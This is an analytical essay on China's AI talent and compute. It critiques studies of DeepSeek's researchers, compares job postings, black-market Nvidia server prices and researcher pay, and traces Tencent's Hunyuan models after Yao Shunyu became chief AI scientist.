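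One or two employees may live abroad or have an unusual past, but errors in OpenAlex are a much simpler explanation for most of this. The update also suggests that the records are unstable. In 2025, 14 of the 28 Key Team members with known affiliations had worked only in China. A year later the number was 10. Nearly all of these people had spent the year at DeepSeek, so the drop probably came from changes in the records, not from new jobs abroad.

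These errors affect some findings more than others. When OpenAlex merges the records of a DeepSeek engineer and an American doctor with the same name, the engineer's record gains the doctor's US career and citations. Merging therefore makes the share of authors with purely Chinese careers look too low, so it doesn't undermine the finding that more than half never worked elsewhere. Matching an engineer to the wrong person could make the share look too high or too low. The findings about citations and time spent in the United States are much weaker. Nine people in the 2025 study had spent five or more years in the United States, and Zegart and Johnston describe them as some of the most influential in the group. One of the nine appears only as "B. Zhang", and Zhang is one of the most common surnames in China.

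### The Key Team

The update cannot be right that the Key Team has stayed the same. Its members must have worked on every paper, so nobody can join and the team can only shrink as DeepSeek publishes more. One of the 31 people in the 2025 list, Fuli Luo, had already left DeepSeek by December 2024, according to the author list in Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, and is on neither of the two papers since R1. Unless the 2025 list missed someone, at most 30 people can have worked on all seven papers.

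The other 30 names appear on both new papers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) marks three of them as having left, so 27 of the original 31 were still at the company in the spring of 2026. That is a low rate of loss for a company whose rivals would love to hire its staff, and it helps explain why Liang talks about keeping the team together as achievable. The V4 paper marks ten departures in all. According to Chinese press reports cited by TechNode, at least five core researchers had left since mid-2025, from teams including those working on base models and reasoning. The three from the Key Team include Daya Guo, one of four people DeepSeek named as core contributors to an earlier coding model. How much the loss of 4 people out of 31 matters depends on who they are.

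### Citations as a measure of experience

A citation to a paper with 200 authors counts once for each of them. The R1 paper therefore raised the totals of everyone on it by the same amount, however much each had contributed. The Hoover Institution update attributes part of the rise in citations to DeepSeek's own 2025 papers. It gives the Key Team's earlier median as roughly 700, not the 501 in the white paper. On that basis, the median rose by about 500 for the Key Team and by about 430 for everyone. A few shared papers that raised every author's total would be expected to produce such similar increases.

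The 2025 figures suffer less from this problem, since R1 was only a few weeks old when Zegart and Johnston collected them. They compared DeepSeek with the 265 people credited on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and concluded that many of DeepSeek's central contributors were better published and more consistently cited. The median for OpenAI's authors was 338 citations, below the Key Team's 501 but above the 249 for all of DeepSeek's authors. However, comparing the Key Team with OpenAI sets a selected group against a full list. Across both full lists, OpenAI has the higher median, and its average of 4,403 citations is about four times DeepSeek's.

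Merged profiles may also have made DeepSeek's staff look more senior than they are. Its authors supposedly averaged 61 publications each, which is very high for a company that says it hires mainly recent graduates and doctoral students. Liang's description of his team as young may be more accurate than Zegart and Johnston suggest.

### One successful company

DeepSeek was studied because it succeeded. A successful company will have capable staff, so examining them shows little about how many more such people the country has. Zegart and Johnston nonetheless treat DeepSeek as evidence of a national supply of talent. To test that, they would need the same records for Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba, and ideally for a few Chinese laboratories that failed. If the failed laboratories had equally well-qualified staff, China would have plenty of talent and something else would explain success. The supply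 would be thin if DeepSeek had hired most of the good people.

Studying one employer also makes the 70.3% figure hard to interpret. Nearly everyone who works on a DeepSeek paper has ended up in China, at least for a time. The sample excludes Chinese researchers who went to California and stayed at OpenAI, so the figure doesn't measure what share of Chinese researchers abroad go home. For a sample selected this way, 70.3% is surprisingly low. Some of the remaining 30% may have left China after working for DeepSeek, and others may have been misidentified.

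The update also reports that most of the 13 authors with five or more years in the United States returned to China, and that longer stays did not make people less likely to return. A sample of 13 is too small to detect anything but a very large effect.

### What job advertisements ask for

Job advertisements cover more companies. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) collected the openings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba for the Epoch AI study *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*. They compared the minimum experience required for technical jobs with that at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. The Chinese companies asked for 1.6 years on average and the American ones for 5.5.

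Much of this difference comes from advertisements that state no number of years. Wu and colleagues explain that these are counted as requiring no experience in the Chinese average of 1.6 years. Among jobs that give a figure, the Chinese average is 3.4 years and the American one is still 5.5, so the gap falls from 3.9 years to 2.1. A little over half of the Chinese advertisements must have been counted as zero to lower the average from 3.4 to 1.6. Some of these are for new graduates, and others may be for senior people whose experience the company prefers to judge at interview.

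A note to the chart describes a different rule, which counts only jobs aimed at students and new graduates as zero and excludes other advertisements without a figure. Because the treatment of these jobs makes so much difference, 3.4 against 5.5 is the safer comparison.

Even that comparison covers only jobs advertised publicly on one day, 23 June 2026, and companies seldom recruit a head of research that way. DeepSeek had only 47 of the 1,604 openings, so the results mainly reflect hiring at the larger companies.

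Some of the advertised jobs involve coping with a shortage of chips. ByteDance advertised for someone to get more inference out of its Nvidia hardware. It also wanted someone to optimise AI systems across different kinds of chip, preferably with experience of Huawei's Ascend and of chips from Cambricon, another Chinese designer. American laboratories also hire people to make chips run faster, but they have far less reason to employ engineers to move their software onto substitutes that are harder to use. Chinese companies are to some extent using skilled labour in place of chips, and those people are then unavailable for other research.

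### Three explanations for the low requirements

The experience requirements in job advertisements are a poor guide to how many people have already worked on frontier models. The American average of 5.5 years reaches back before ChatGPT, so the requirements must refer largely to general experience in software or machine learning. China has had large internet companies for two decades, so it is unlikely to lack engineers with five years of experience. Chinese companies may ask for less because people with long experience of frontier models are hard to find, and a company that cannot find them may well decide to train its own. Yao Shunyu dates the start of this kind of work at Chinese companies to 2023, so hardly anyone could have done it there for more than three and a half years by June 2026.

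Companies may also prefer young people. Wu and colleagues quote Liang as saying that DeepSeek hires for ability, not experience, and ByteDance has a programme called Top Seed for students and recent graduates. Lambert, too, thought the laboratories' reliance on students was mostly a strength. Young staff also cost less. The preference may have begun as a necessity, even if it is sincere, because a founder who cannot attract senior researchers has good reason to praise young ones.

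Hiring customs could explain much of the difference without either of these. The Chinese government urges universities to make campus recruitment the main route into work for graduates, and the education ministry runs campaigns that aim to offer each job-seeking graduate at least five openings. Campus recruitment accounts for nearly 20% of the engineering openings in Epoch AI's Chinese data. US employment law may also contribute. Wu and colleagues suggest that a programme open only to students and recent graduates might break it, so American companies may have to recruit young people in other ways.

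Campus recruitment cannot explain the gap among jobs that state a figure, unless the custom also lowers what companies ask of everyone else. A comparison with ordinary Chinese software companies would help. If they ask for equally little experience, the AI companies are probably just following custom. If they ask for five years, the AI companies are departing from custom, either by choice or out of necessity. Wu and colleagues make no such comparison, and the advertisements fit all three explanations about equally well. The pay offered to senior researchers would be a better test, since a company that really prefers younger researchers has no reason to compete for senior ones.

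### From strong talent to weak chip controls

Zegart and Johnston conclude that the talent behind DeepSeek is a challenge to US leadership that chip controls and investment in computing "alone cannot address". In a summary of the white paper, they call these measures necessary but insufficient. In one important respect, evidence of strong Chinese researchers suggests that chips matter more, although many readers will take it to mean that they matter less.

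China's models trail America's. The better China's researchers are, the less of that lag can be due to differences in talent. If they were just as good and as numerous as American researchers, the whole lag would have to come from something else, and compute would be the obvious candidate.

A shortage of data or research leadership, as well as of compute, could hold good researchers back. DeepSeek's own staff give a mixed account of what limits their model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists three weaknesses compared with closed models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world directly to using less compute for training. The model also needs longer answers to reach the same quality and does worse on complex tasks. DeepSeek plans to address these two weaknesses mainly by improving its methods.

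Strong researchers may also make extra chips more valuable, depending on the elasticity of substitution. The table shows how much a laboratory with one-twentieth of its rival's compute would gain by doubling its own compute. It uses the earlier formula with equal weights.

| Elasticity s | If it also has one-twentieth of the rival's research labour | If its research labour equals the rival's |
|---|---|---|
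| 0.5 | 33% | 91% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 46% | 16% |

When researchers cannot easily replace compute, as in the top row, strong talent makes chips far more valuable, so chip controls do the most damage to the kind of laboratory that Zegart and Johnston describe. When replacement is easy, as in the bottom row, good researchers make up for much of the chip shortage and the controls achieve less. The argument that talent weakens the controls holds only under conditions like those in the bottom row. We can't tell from career histories which row is right, and the published estimates of s cover all three rows.

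A more modest version of the argument does not depend on the elasticity. Chip controls do not stop China from training researchers, so if it later obtains many more chips, through its own factories or a change in US policy, it will already have people who know how to use them. The US lead could then shrink quickly. Despite their errors, the Hoover data support this reasonably well, because they show that a Chinese company can staff a strong laboratory largely from Chinese universities. But this argument applies only once the chip shortage eases, so it does not show what limits China now.

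### The ability to set new directions

Neither study measures senior research leadership. An affiliation shows where someone worked, and a citation count shows how often others cited their papers. Someone who proposed a paper's central idea gets the same credit as someone who ran its tests. These roles are especially hard to tell apart at DeepSeek because the V3.2 and V4 papers list authors alphabetically by first name.

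The closest thing to a sign of leadership in the data is the title "core contributor", which DeepSeek gave to 18 of the 194 people on the R1 paper. Zegart and Johnston think the title may mark a leadership tier, but it could equally mark those who did the most work. The decision to build a reasoning model, and to use scarce chips on it, may have come from someone who wrote none of the code.

The experience requirements in job advertisements have a similar weakness. Eight years of running large clusters would satisfy almost any of them, but would not show that a candidate could recognise a promising idea before anyone else had tested it. The young researcher who devised multi-head latent attention might not have qualified for most of the American jobs.

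A study of leadership would have to start from ideas rather than people. It could record who proposed each important advance of the past few years, who agreed to fund it, and what evidence they had at the time. It would also need to include the ideas that laboratories rejected, which rarely appear in print.

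## Chip prices and researchers' pay

If Chinese developers are short of chips or researchers, they should be willing to pay more for them than American companies do. A company that can buy as many chips as it likes keeps buying until one more would be worth no more than its price, and it hires researchers the same way. What it pays is therefore a rough guide to what the last chip or researcher is worth to it.

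Chip prices understate the shortage when supply is rationed. Suppose a developer buys 1,000 chips at an acceptable price and then cannot find any more. It would have paid extra for the next one, but the price doesn't reflect that, and the rest of its chip budget goes unspent. Unspent money can therefore be a better sign of rationing than a high price.

### Nvidia servers in Shenzhen

The best-documented price is that of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300s, which belong to the banned Blackwell generation.

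| Date | Asking price in China | US price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $570,000 (4 million yuan) | $500,000 | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | $1 million (7 million yuan) | $550,000 | 1.8 |
| 10 October 2026 | $2.5 million (17 million yuan) | $550,000 | 4.6 |
| Early December 2026 | $3 million | $550,000 | 5.5 |

The first two rows come from a Reuters story in The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. The October prices are from *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), and the last row assumes that the US price has not changed since. Fang (方, 2026) relays the December quote from the South China Morning Post in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*. A week earlier, Ferreira (2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US level, in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

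Reuters' sources attributed the spring price increase to strong demand and a crackdown on smuggling, especially the March prosecution of a Supermicro co-founder. Beijing also contributed by holding up H200s at the border, so the premium reflects both US and Chinese restrictions.

Old hardware also became more expensive. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that servers built on the A100 went from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by mid-2026. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges*, an H200 system that cost 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 was worth 3 million after more than a year of use. Computers normally lose value with age. Some of this increase occurred because memory and other components became more expensive worldwide.

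The small premium in late 2025 suggests that smugglers were supplying most of the buyers willing to deal with them. Many large companies were unwilling because they feared US sanctions, so the small premium does not show that Alibaba or ByteDance had enough chips. The extreme prices of autumn 2026 came too late to explain why Chinese models were behind in 2025. Any slowdown those prices cause will mostly affect later models.

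### Quotes and actual sales

An asking price for a B300 server doesn't mean that one was sold, and many people in the trade have none to sell. Caijing followed a broker, Zhou Zijie, who flew to Shenzhen in August after hearing that the city had 1,000 of the servers in stock. He found 40 or 50 people outside a hotel where an owner was reportedly staying, all of them brokers like himself. The closest he came to a deal was a single server, whose owner would sell it only to someone who also ordered eight more for later delivery. After two months he had sold nothing. By December, resellers told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had long been out of stock.

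Prices also depend on when the server arrives. A contract from 8 September set a price of 10.3 million yuan for delivery within four to eight weeks, when sellers wanted more than 15 million for a server available immediately. Buyers paid the difference partly for speed and partly for certainty, since sellers often broke their promises. Under the contract, a seller who sold the server to another buyer instead had to pay a fine of 30% of the agreed price. A seller who had agreed to 7 million yuan could sell to someone else for 13 million, pay the fine of 2.1 million and still make 3.9 million more. Zhou said the servers available for immediate sale came from these broken deals.

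Several news organisations report a steep rise in chip prices, so prices probably did go up, although the reporters may have talked to the same traders. The exact premium is much less certain.

Much of the demand is also for inference. Reuters reported that Chinese technology companies wanted the most cost-efficient hardware for serving their models, and that use of models from MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba had risen as much as six- or sevenfold between December and February or March. A high price therefore doesn't prove that extra chips would speed up research, but it does make research more expensive, because a laboratory could earn money by using its experimental servers to serve customers instead.

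### What rented chips cost

The premium is far smaller for renting chips than for buying them. The table gives the hourly rent per chip. Monthly Chinese quotes are assumed to be for eight-chip servers and are converted at the exchange rate of the time.

| Chip | Date | In China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | September 2024 | $0.75 | $1.25 |
| H100 | Spring 2026 | $2.00–2.30 | $2.35 |
| B300 | April 2026 | Up to $4.80 | Between $4.55 and $7.72 |
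| H200 | August 2026 | $3.60 | $4.50 |

Two months after Liang Wenfeng called the chip ban DeepSeek's main problem, small Chinese companies were renting out A100s for 40% less than small American companies charged, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China*. Both accounts could be accurate, because the cheap servers came from small vendors, often with smuggled chips, whereas a frontier developer needs thousands of chips on one network.

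TrendForce reports H100 rents in China, and GMT8 Press reports rents elsewhere, using an index from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. That index rose nearly 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, at least as fast as rents in China. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. So a rise in Chinese rents between October and March is not evidence that export controls were hurting China in particular.

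The Chinese H200 rent is from SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month* (2026). The comparison price is the cloud company Nebius's list price before an October increase, from 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. List prices for short rentals tend to be higher than long-term rates, so China's apparent discount may not be real. In a mid-2026 Financial Times survey, Chinese rents matched or exceeded American ones.

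Servers cost several times as much in China as in the US but rented for about the same. At the highest rent that Reuters reported in April, 190,000 yuan a month, a buyer who paid 17 million yuan for a server would need more than seven years to earn the money back. Rents may have risen a lot since then, or very few people may have paid 17 million. Customers could also legally rent the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore, which limited what data centres in China could charge.

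The US rental rule of 19 November threatened much of that foreign supply. Fang reports that B300 rents inside China have risen nearly 10% since mid-November. But outside China, the rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, Stan (2026) reports in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*. Asian data centres were offering Americans the capacity they had intended for Chinese customers.

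This is about as close as the price evidence comes to an experiment. When the rule put part of their supply at risk, Chinese customers bid more for the rest, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had chips to spare. But this evidence covers only a few weeks, and other factors were also pushing American rents down. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply of Nvidia servers.

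### DeepSeek's unspent money

If the leaked minutes are genuine, the clearest case of rationing is DeepSeek's, because Liang doubted it could spend 20 billion yuan on chips in a year. A B300 server cost 7 to 8 million yuan around then, so the money would have bought 2,500 to 2,900 servers. That is more than twice the stock rumoured to be in Shenzhen in August, most of which may not have existed.

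He may have left some of the money unspent only because he was waiting for a reasonable price. By October the price had more than doubled, so 20 billion yuan would have bought fewer than 1,200 servers. A buyer of DeepSeek's size would have pushed the price up further.

### Pay for ordinary AI engineers

Liang did not complain that he had the money to hire researchers but couldn't find any. In December 2025 the Chinese recruitment platform Maimai reported that applicants for AI jobs outnumbered posts for the first time, according to Caixin's *China's AI Talent Supply Outpaces Demand, Survey Shows* (2025). Over the first ten months of 2025, AI postings on the platform rose 544% and applications rose 672%, so applications per post rose by about a fifth.

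This was hardly a glut, since the ratio had only just passed one, compared with 2.23 for all internet and technology jobs in Maimai's survey. Other platforms also recorded a much smaller boom than Maimai did. Boss Zhipin counted 74% more AI postings in 2025, and Zhaopin found that AI-related hiring rose 11% in the third quarter. The platforms presumably define AI jobs differently.

Pay is better evidence that ordinary engineers are plentiful. New AI jobs on Maimai offered an average of 61,764 yuan a month, or about $105,000 a year, and the average had been above 60,000 yuan for three years. If employers had been running out of candidates, such a rapid increase in hiring should have pushed pay up. The share of non-technical posts also grew, from 12% to 17%, which may have held the average down a little. In the US, median pay for computer and information research scientists was about $141,000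 in May 2024, according to government statistics. AI staff therefore earn somewhat less in China than in America, although servers cost several times more on China's black market.

The market is much tighter than average for people who can train language models. These engineers earn an average of more than a million yuan a year, and new PhDs from top institutions can earn over 3 million ($440,000), according to Caixin's *China’s AI Hiring Boom Belies a Struggling Job Market* (2026). Computer science graduates from elite universities earn at most 600,000 yuan at internet companies. These figures come from an AI-generated summary that Caixin prints with the article, so they warrant some caution.

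Caixin adds that six months at DeepSeek can greatly increase what a young engineer is worth to other employers. This supports the talent-depth position, because companies would not pay much for six months of experience they could easily provide themselves. Most university courses caught up with language models only in 2025, so the shortage may ease as students from the updated courses graduate.

### Bids for the best-known researchers

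Reports of what the most famous researchers earn are less reliable. In December 2024, Chinese newspapers said that the phone maker Xiaomi had offered 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) a year to Fuli Luo, formerly of DeepSeek. Other reports in September 2025 said that Tencent had hired Yao Shunyu for up to 100 million yuan, but Tencent dismissed this as a rumour.

American offers have been far larger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That summer the New York Times reported that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years, or roughly 45 times as much per year as Luo was offered.

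A research leader is worth more to a company with more compute. If a research director makes experiments 5% more productive, that is worth about $500 million a year to a company with $10 billion of research compute, and $25 million to one with $500 million. Having fewer chips might therefore lead Chinese companies to bid less for research leaders, even if those leaders are just as scarce in China as elsewhere. If so, leaders' pay should rise sharply when Chinese companies get more chips.

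Rivalry between employers also inflates pay. Meta may value a researcher partly because hiring that person keeps them from working for OpenAI. When one Chinese company outbids another for a researcher, the number of researchers in China stays the same, whereas a server smuggled into the country adds to its compute.

### Wages, servers and headcounts

Staff costs are a small part of what DeepSeek would like to spend. At a million yuan each, the nearly 300 researchers and engineers on its V4 paper would cost about 300 million yuan a year. If 20 billion yuan of chips lasted four years, they would cost 5 billion a year, and pay would be about 6% of the total. At 3 million yuan each, pay would be about 15%. These rough figures leave out stock options. Ho and Whitfill's guess about rich American laboratories implies that staff account for at most 25% to 41% of research spending there.

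Researchers can matter a lot even if their wage bill is small. DeepSeek could lose 6% of its chips with little effect, but if it lost all its staff, the remaining chips would be useless to it. The wage bill depends on what it costs to hire one more person, which may have little to do with what the whole team is worth.

Chips are rationed, ordinary engineers are easy to find, and a few famous researchers attract very high offers. Pay depends more on skills than on age or seniority. A new PhD who can train language models may earn several times as much as an older colleague who cannot.

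The small size of Chinese laboratories is harder to explain. In early December, the price of one B300 server in China would have paid twenty language-model engineers for a year. In the United States, it would have paid about four research scientists at the median salary. Chinese developers thus have a strong reason to use people instead of chips. Yet Moonshot has just over 300 employees and MiniMax just over 400, according to Caixin. Startups may not be able to afford more, but DeepSeek could afford thousands. Perhaps extra engineers would achieve little without extra chips to run their experiments. Or the people DeepSeek wants may be much rarer than Maimai's applicants, which would explain why employers pay 3 million yuan for someone just out of university.

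## Comparisons between companies

Chinese AI companies all face the same US chip rules, but they differ greatly in how much compute they have and in who runs their research. Comparing them gives a rough test of whether compute or senior research leadership determines how good a company's models are. If compute does, the companies with the most chips should have the best models. If leadership does, a company's results should change after it gains or loses a leader, even when its chip supply stays about the same.

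The relevant measure is whether a company gained or lost ground on its rivals over the same months, because nearly every developer's models improve each year. Tencent's 2026 models would probably have beaten its 2025 ones under any leader.

### Whether the richest companies lead

ByteDance spends by far the most. Cheng (2026), in *Tencent's Hunyuan may shift toward world models after leadership change*, cites a Bloomberg report that ByteDance was considering capital expenditure of up to $70 billion in 2026. Alibaba spent 126 billion yuan ($18.6 billion) in the year to March 2026, and Tencent spent 79.2 billion yuan ($11.7 billion) in 2025. DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in its funding round. Capital expenditure pays for much more than AI chips, so these figures give only a rough ranking.

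Tencent has much more money than Moonshot, DeepSeek or Zhipu, but its new model, Hy4, ranked below models from all three in tests of practical tasks. Radar Digital's *Tencent Hy4* (2026) reports the scores, which the testing company Vals AI published on 4 November 2026. Hy4 came 13th of 33 models overall and fourth among open models, behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash (one of its smaller models) and Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

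Tencent's Hy4 was the highest-ranked Chinese model on another independent ranking, Agent Arena, after more than 12,000 sessions, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元Hy4拿下Arena中国模型第一，实验室排名全球第五但单模型列第13* (2026). Agent Arena scores models on long tasks that real users give them, by whether the task succeeded, whether the user was satisfied and whether the model used its tools reliably. Any ByteDance model on the list therefore ranked below Hy4, even though Tencent has a far smaller budget.

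Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, is too hard to distinguish between the Chinese companies' models. Tencent's Hy4 preview passed 1.6% of attempts, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1.2%, GLM-5.3 0.4%, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max none. The scores are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests about 500 attempts per model, so Tencent's lead over DeepSeek would be two attempts.

Newcomers have also done well. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including the phone maker Xiaomi, which released its first MiMo models only in 2025. According to Artificial Analysis's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), by April 2026 Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro was tied with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 for first place among open models, with 54 points on an index of reasoning, knowledge and coding tests. Fuli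 Luo, formerly of DeepSeek, leads the MiMo team. Xiaomi is a large company with money for chips, but so are several companies with weaker models.

All this is evidence against the simplest compute explanation, that the company with the most chips has the best model. It is weaker evidence against compute mattering at all, because a company's total is a poor guide to how much compute its language-model researchers get. Suppose an internet company has ten times as many chips as a startup, uses 80% of them to serve customers, and divides the rest equally among language, video, image and speech models. Its language team then gets half as many chips as the startup owns. If the startup uses half its chips for research on one language model, the two teams have the same amount of research compute. These proportions are invented, but Lin Junyang's complaint about customer orders at Alibaba suggests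 that they are not absurd.

All these companies also copy the leaders and one another, so compute may affect their ranking within China less than it would if one of them were trying to find the next big advance by itself.

### DeepSeek and ByteDance

Both explanations predict that ByteDance would outperform DeepSeek. ByteDance has far more compute, and its research group, Seed, is led by Wu Yonghui, who joined in early 2025 after about 17 years at Google.

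ByteDance seems to lead in video. Gul describes its Seedance model as one of the most capable video generators. Its position in language models is less clear. In one early 2026 ranking by blind user votes, a preview of its Seed 2.0 model scored 1,318 points, almost the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 1,321. But only 331 people had voted on the ByteDance model, and the margin of error was 31 points either way. The result is good for ByteDance if it holds up, but the Agent Arena list suggests it did not put the company ahead of its Chinese rivals for long.

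DeepSeek has stayed close to the top of the open models with much less compute. Its V4 Pro scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index in April, two points behind the leaders. The revised version released in August scored 53 and ranked third among open models, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*.

In his 2024 interview, Liang Wenfeng said that DeepSeek did not usually assign roles in advance. Researchers brought their own ideas and asked colleagues to join them, and management assigned people and chips once an idea looked promising. Because DeepSeek has never had a cloud business like Alibaba's, fewer customers competed for its chips. Most of its early core team has stayed, so people who have worked on several generations of models can judge new proposals.

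A stable team that chooses experiments well would explain how DeepSeek keeps up with ByteDance. Luck could also explain a single success, since dozens of Chinese companies trained language models and one small company was likely to do surprisingly well by chance. But it is a poor explanation for DeepSeek's whole record, because V2, V3, R1 and V4 were all strong when they came out. DeepSeek no longer stands out as it did in January 2025, because Moonshot and Zhipu now do about as well. Much less is known about how stable their teams are.

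The comparison gives little support to the idea that hiring one senior person from an American laboratory is enough. ByteDance hired Wu ten months before Tencent made a similar hire, and it had more compute. But the comparison doesn't show how ByteDance would have done without Wu.

### Tencent before Yao Shunyu

Tencent is the closest thing to a test of leadership, because its language models lagged even though it had money and staff. Pandaily's *Tencent Steps Up Core AI Push* (2025) reports that Tencent had been recruiting aggressively at premium pay since late 2024. It launched more than 30 models in 2025 but still faced growing pressure from ByteDance's chatbot Doubao. Jiang's *10 Key Reflections on China's Tech Giant Tencent's AI Second Half* (2026) reports that Yao later admitted Tencent's models and products had taken plenty of detours.

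In October 2025, Tencent's HunYuan Image 3.0 took first place in a blind-vote ranking of image generators (China Daily, 2025). Tencent could evidently build an excellent model before it changed leaders, at least in a field where it had long experience.

On 17 December 2025 Tencent made Yao, then 28, its chief AI scientist. He came from OpenAI, where he worked on Operator and Deep Research, two early agents that use the web. Before that he had helped invent ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and actions such as looking something up. According to Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026), he reports to Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as chief scientist, and to the head of its engineering group, Lu Shan, as leader of the departments for language models and AI infrastructure.

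### What Tencent changed

The December reorganisation created separate departments for AI infrastructure, AI data and a data computing platform. Tencent later dissolved an older research division, its AI Lab, and moved the lab's core researchers into Yao's language-model department. It also hired several people from the ByteDance teams that build training infrastructure and do post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and carry out tasks. In July 2026 Tian Yonglong, another former OpenAI researcher, joined the department. Cheng reports that Tian was to replace Han Hu, the head of multimodal understanding (work on models that interpret images as well as text), who had reportedly resigned.

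Yao described his approach in June, in an on-stage conversation with the Tencent executive Dowson Tong. He said, according to the translation in Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026), that his team had completely rebuilt the infrastructure for pre-training (the first and largest stage of training, mainly on text) and for reinforcement learning. The team also made big changes to the data and its internal tests. He thought the algorithms were simple by comparison. He said there was no clear formula for deciding whom to hire, when to release a model and what to give up, and called these decisions "highly taste-driven".

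In one of those decisions, Yao lent his strongest post-training staff to Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao before his own new model was ready. Many of his engineers did not understand why. Yao said the loan helped win the product team's trust, and he later used lessons from Yuanbao's users to improve the models.

Yao mostly organised known methods better, using what he had learned at a frontier laboratory, and none of this is a new research direction. That is valuable leadership, but on the talent-depth position, hiring someone with frontier experience would bring much the same benefit. In the same conversation, Yao said he hoped to bring more frontier exploration to Tencent.

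Yao's arrival did not prevent ordinary mistakes either. Cheng cites a report that a bad batch of data damaged the Hy3 model in late May, about a month before its release. Yao reportedly told the team that anyone who let it happen again would have to leave.

### Hunyuan's results before and after

There seem to be no independent scores on the same test for the last Hunyuan model before Yao and the first one after him, which a clean comparison would need. Tencent released HY 2.0 on 5 December, 12 days before announcing the new departments, so the model mostly belongs to the period before him, although Pandaily treats it as an early result of the reorganisation. Yao may have influenced it if he was already at the company, as press reports from September suggest.

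The later models are easier to follow. In the table, size is the total number of parameters, followed after the slash by the number of active parameters, which are those used to process any one word.

| Release in 2026 | Model | Size, billions | Independent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Hy3 preview | 295 / 21 | 42 on the Artificial Analysis index |
| 6 July | Hy3 | 295 / 21 | No score comparable with the preview's |
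| Late August | Hy4 preview | 770 / 49 | 53.2% on the Vals test; 25th on Agent Arena |
| 4 November | Hy4 | Probably unchanged | 59.4% on the Vals test; 13th on Agent Arena |

Four months after Yao's appointment, Tencent was still well behind. Its Hy3 preview scored 42 points, above the median of 28 for similar open models, according to Dataconomy's *Hy3-preview (Reasoning)*, but 10 points below DeepSeek and 12 below the leading open models. Its results varied widely by subject in Artificial Analysis' *Hy3-preview*, with 92.7% on a test of telecom customer service and 4.6% on one of physics reasoning.

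It is unclear how Hy3 compares with other companies' models. Tencent's own tests put it close to GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Cheng describes those models as comparable in size to Hy3, but GLM-5.2 has more than twice as many parameters and V4 Pro more than five times as many, so matching them would be impressive. Doubleword's *Hy3-FP8* lists a score of only 25.3 for Hy3 on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index. The low score probably reflects a change in the index's tests since April rather than a sharp drop in quality, but it doesn't confirm Tencent's claim.

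By November Tencent had caught up with its Chinese rivals. Its Hy4 model ranked first among Chinese models on Agent Arena, and only three open models beat it on the Vals test. Hy4 was also cheap to use, at a median of $0.57 per Agent Arena task, against $1.47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In its launch announcement, Tencent (2026) placed Hy4 among the world's leading open-source systems. That description is fair, although developers could download the model only from 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

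These results may understate the change since 2025. Yao thinks Chinese developers tend to tune their models to do well on public rankings, and his team has stopped doing so. If tuning inflated the scores of earlier Hunyuan models, stopping it would hide some of the real improvement.

Tencent remained behind the American companies. Its Hy4 was the top Chinese model on Agent Arena, but 12 foreign models ranked above it. Arena ranked Tencent fifth among laboratories, so those 12 models apparently came from only four laboratories.

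### How much a larger budget explains

Part of Tencent's improvement came from building a much bigger model. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about new models, noted the jump in size from Hy3 to the Hy4 preview less than two months later. Active parameters rose from 21 billion to 49 billion. Pre-training compute is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters times the amount of training text, so pre-training on the same amount of text would take about 2.3 times as much compute.

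If compute per frontier training run grew 4.2-fold a year, as McGuire estimates, it would have grown only 1.6-fold in the four months between the two previews. Tencent was therefore catching up in scale as well as in quality. Its new model had as many active parameters as DeepSeek V4 Pro and performed about as well as one would expect from that. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* attributes the improvement to stronger pre-training and "a substantially larger post-training run", which also takes more compute.

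The improvement between the Hy4 preview and the final version is harder to explain by model size, which probably did not change. In just over two months, the model gained six points on the Vals test and rose 12 places on Agent Arena. Its Vals score on computer terminal tasks jumped from 8% to 39%, which suggests that the team found and fixed a particular weakness. Yao had said that he released previews partly to learn about such faults from users.

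Tencent also agreed to rent the 15,000 Nvidia B200s in Japan in the month Yao was appointed, and the first H200s arrived in August 2026. The test requires a change of leader while compute stays similar, but Tencent's leader and compute changed together.

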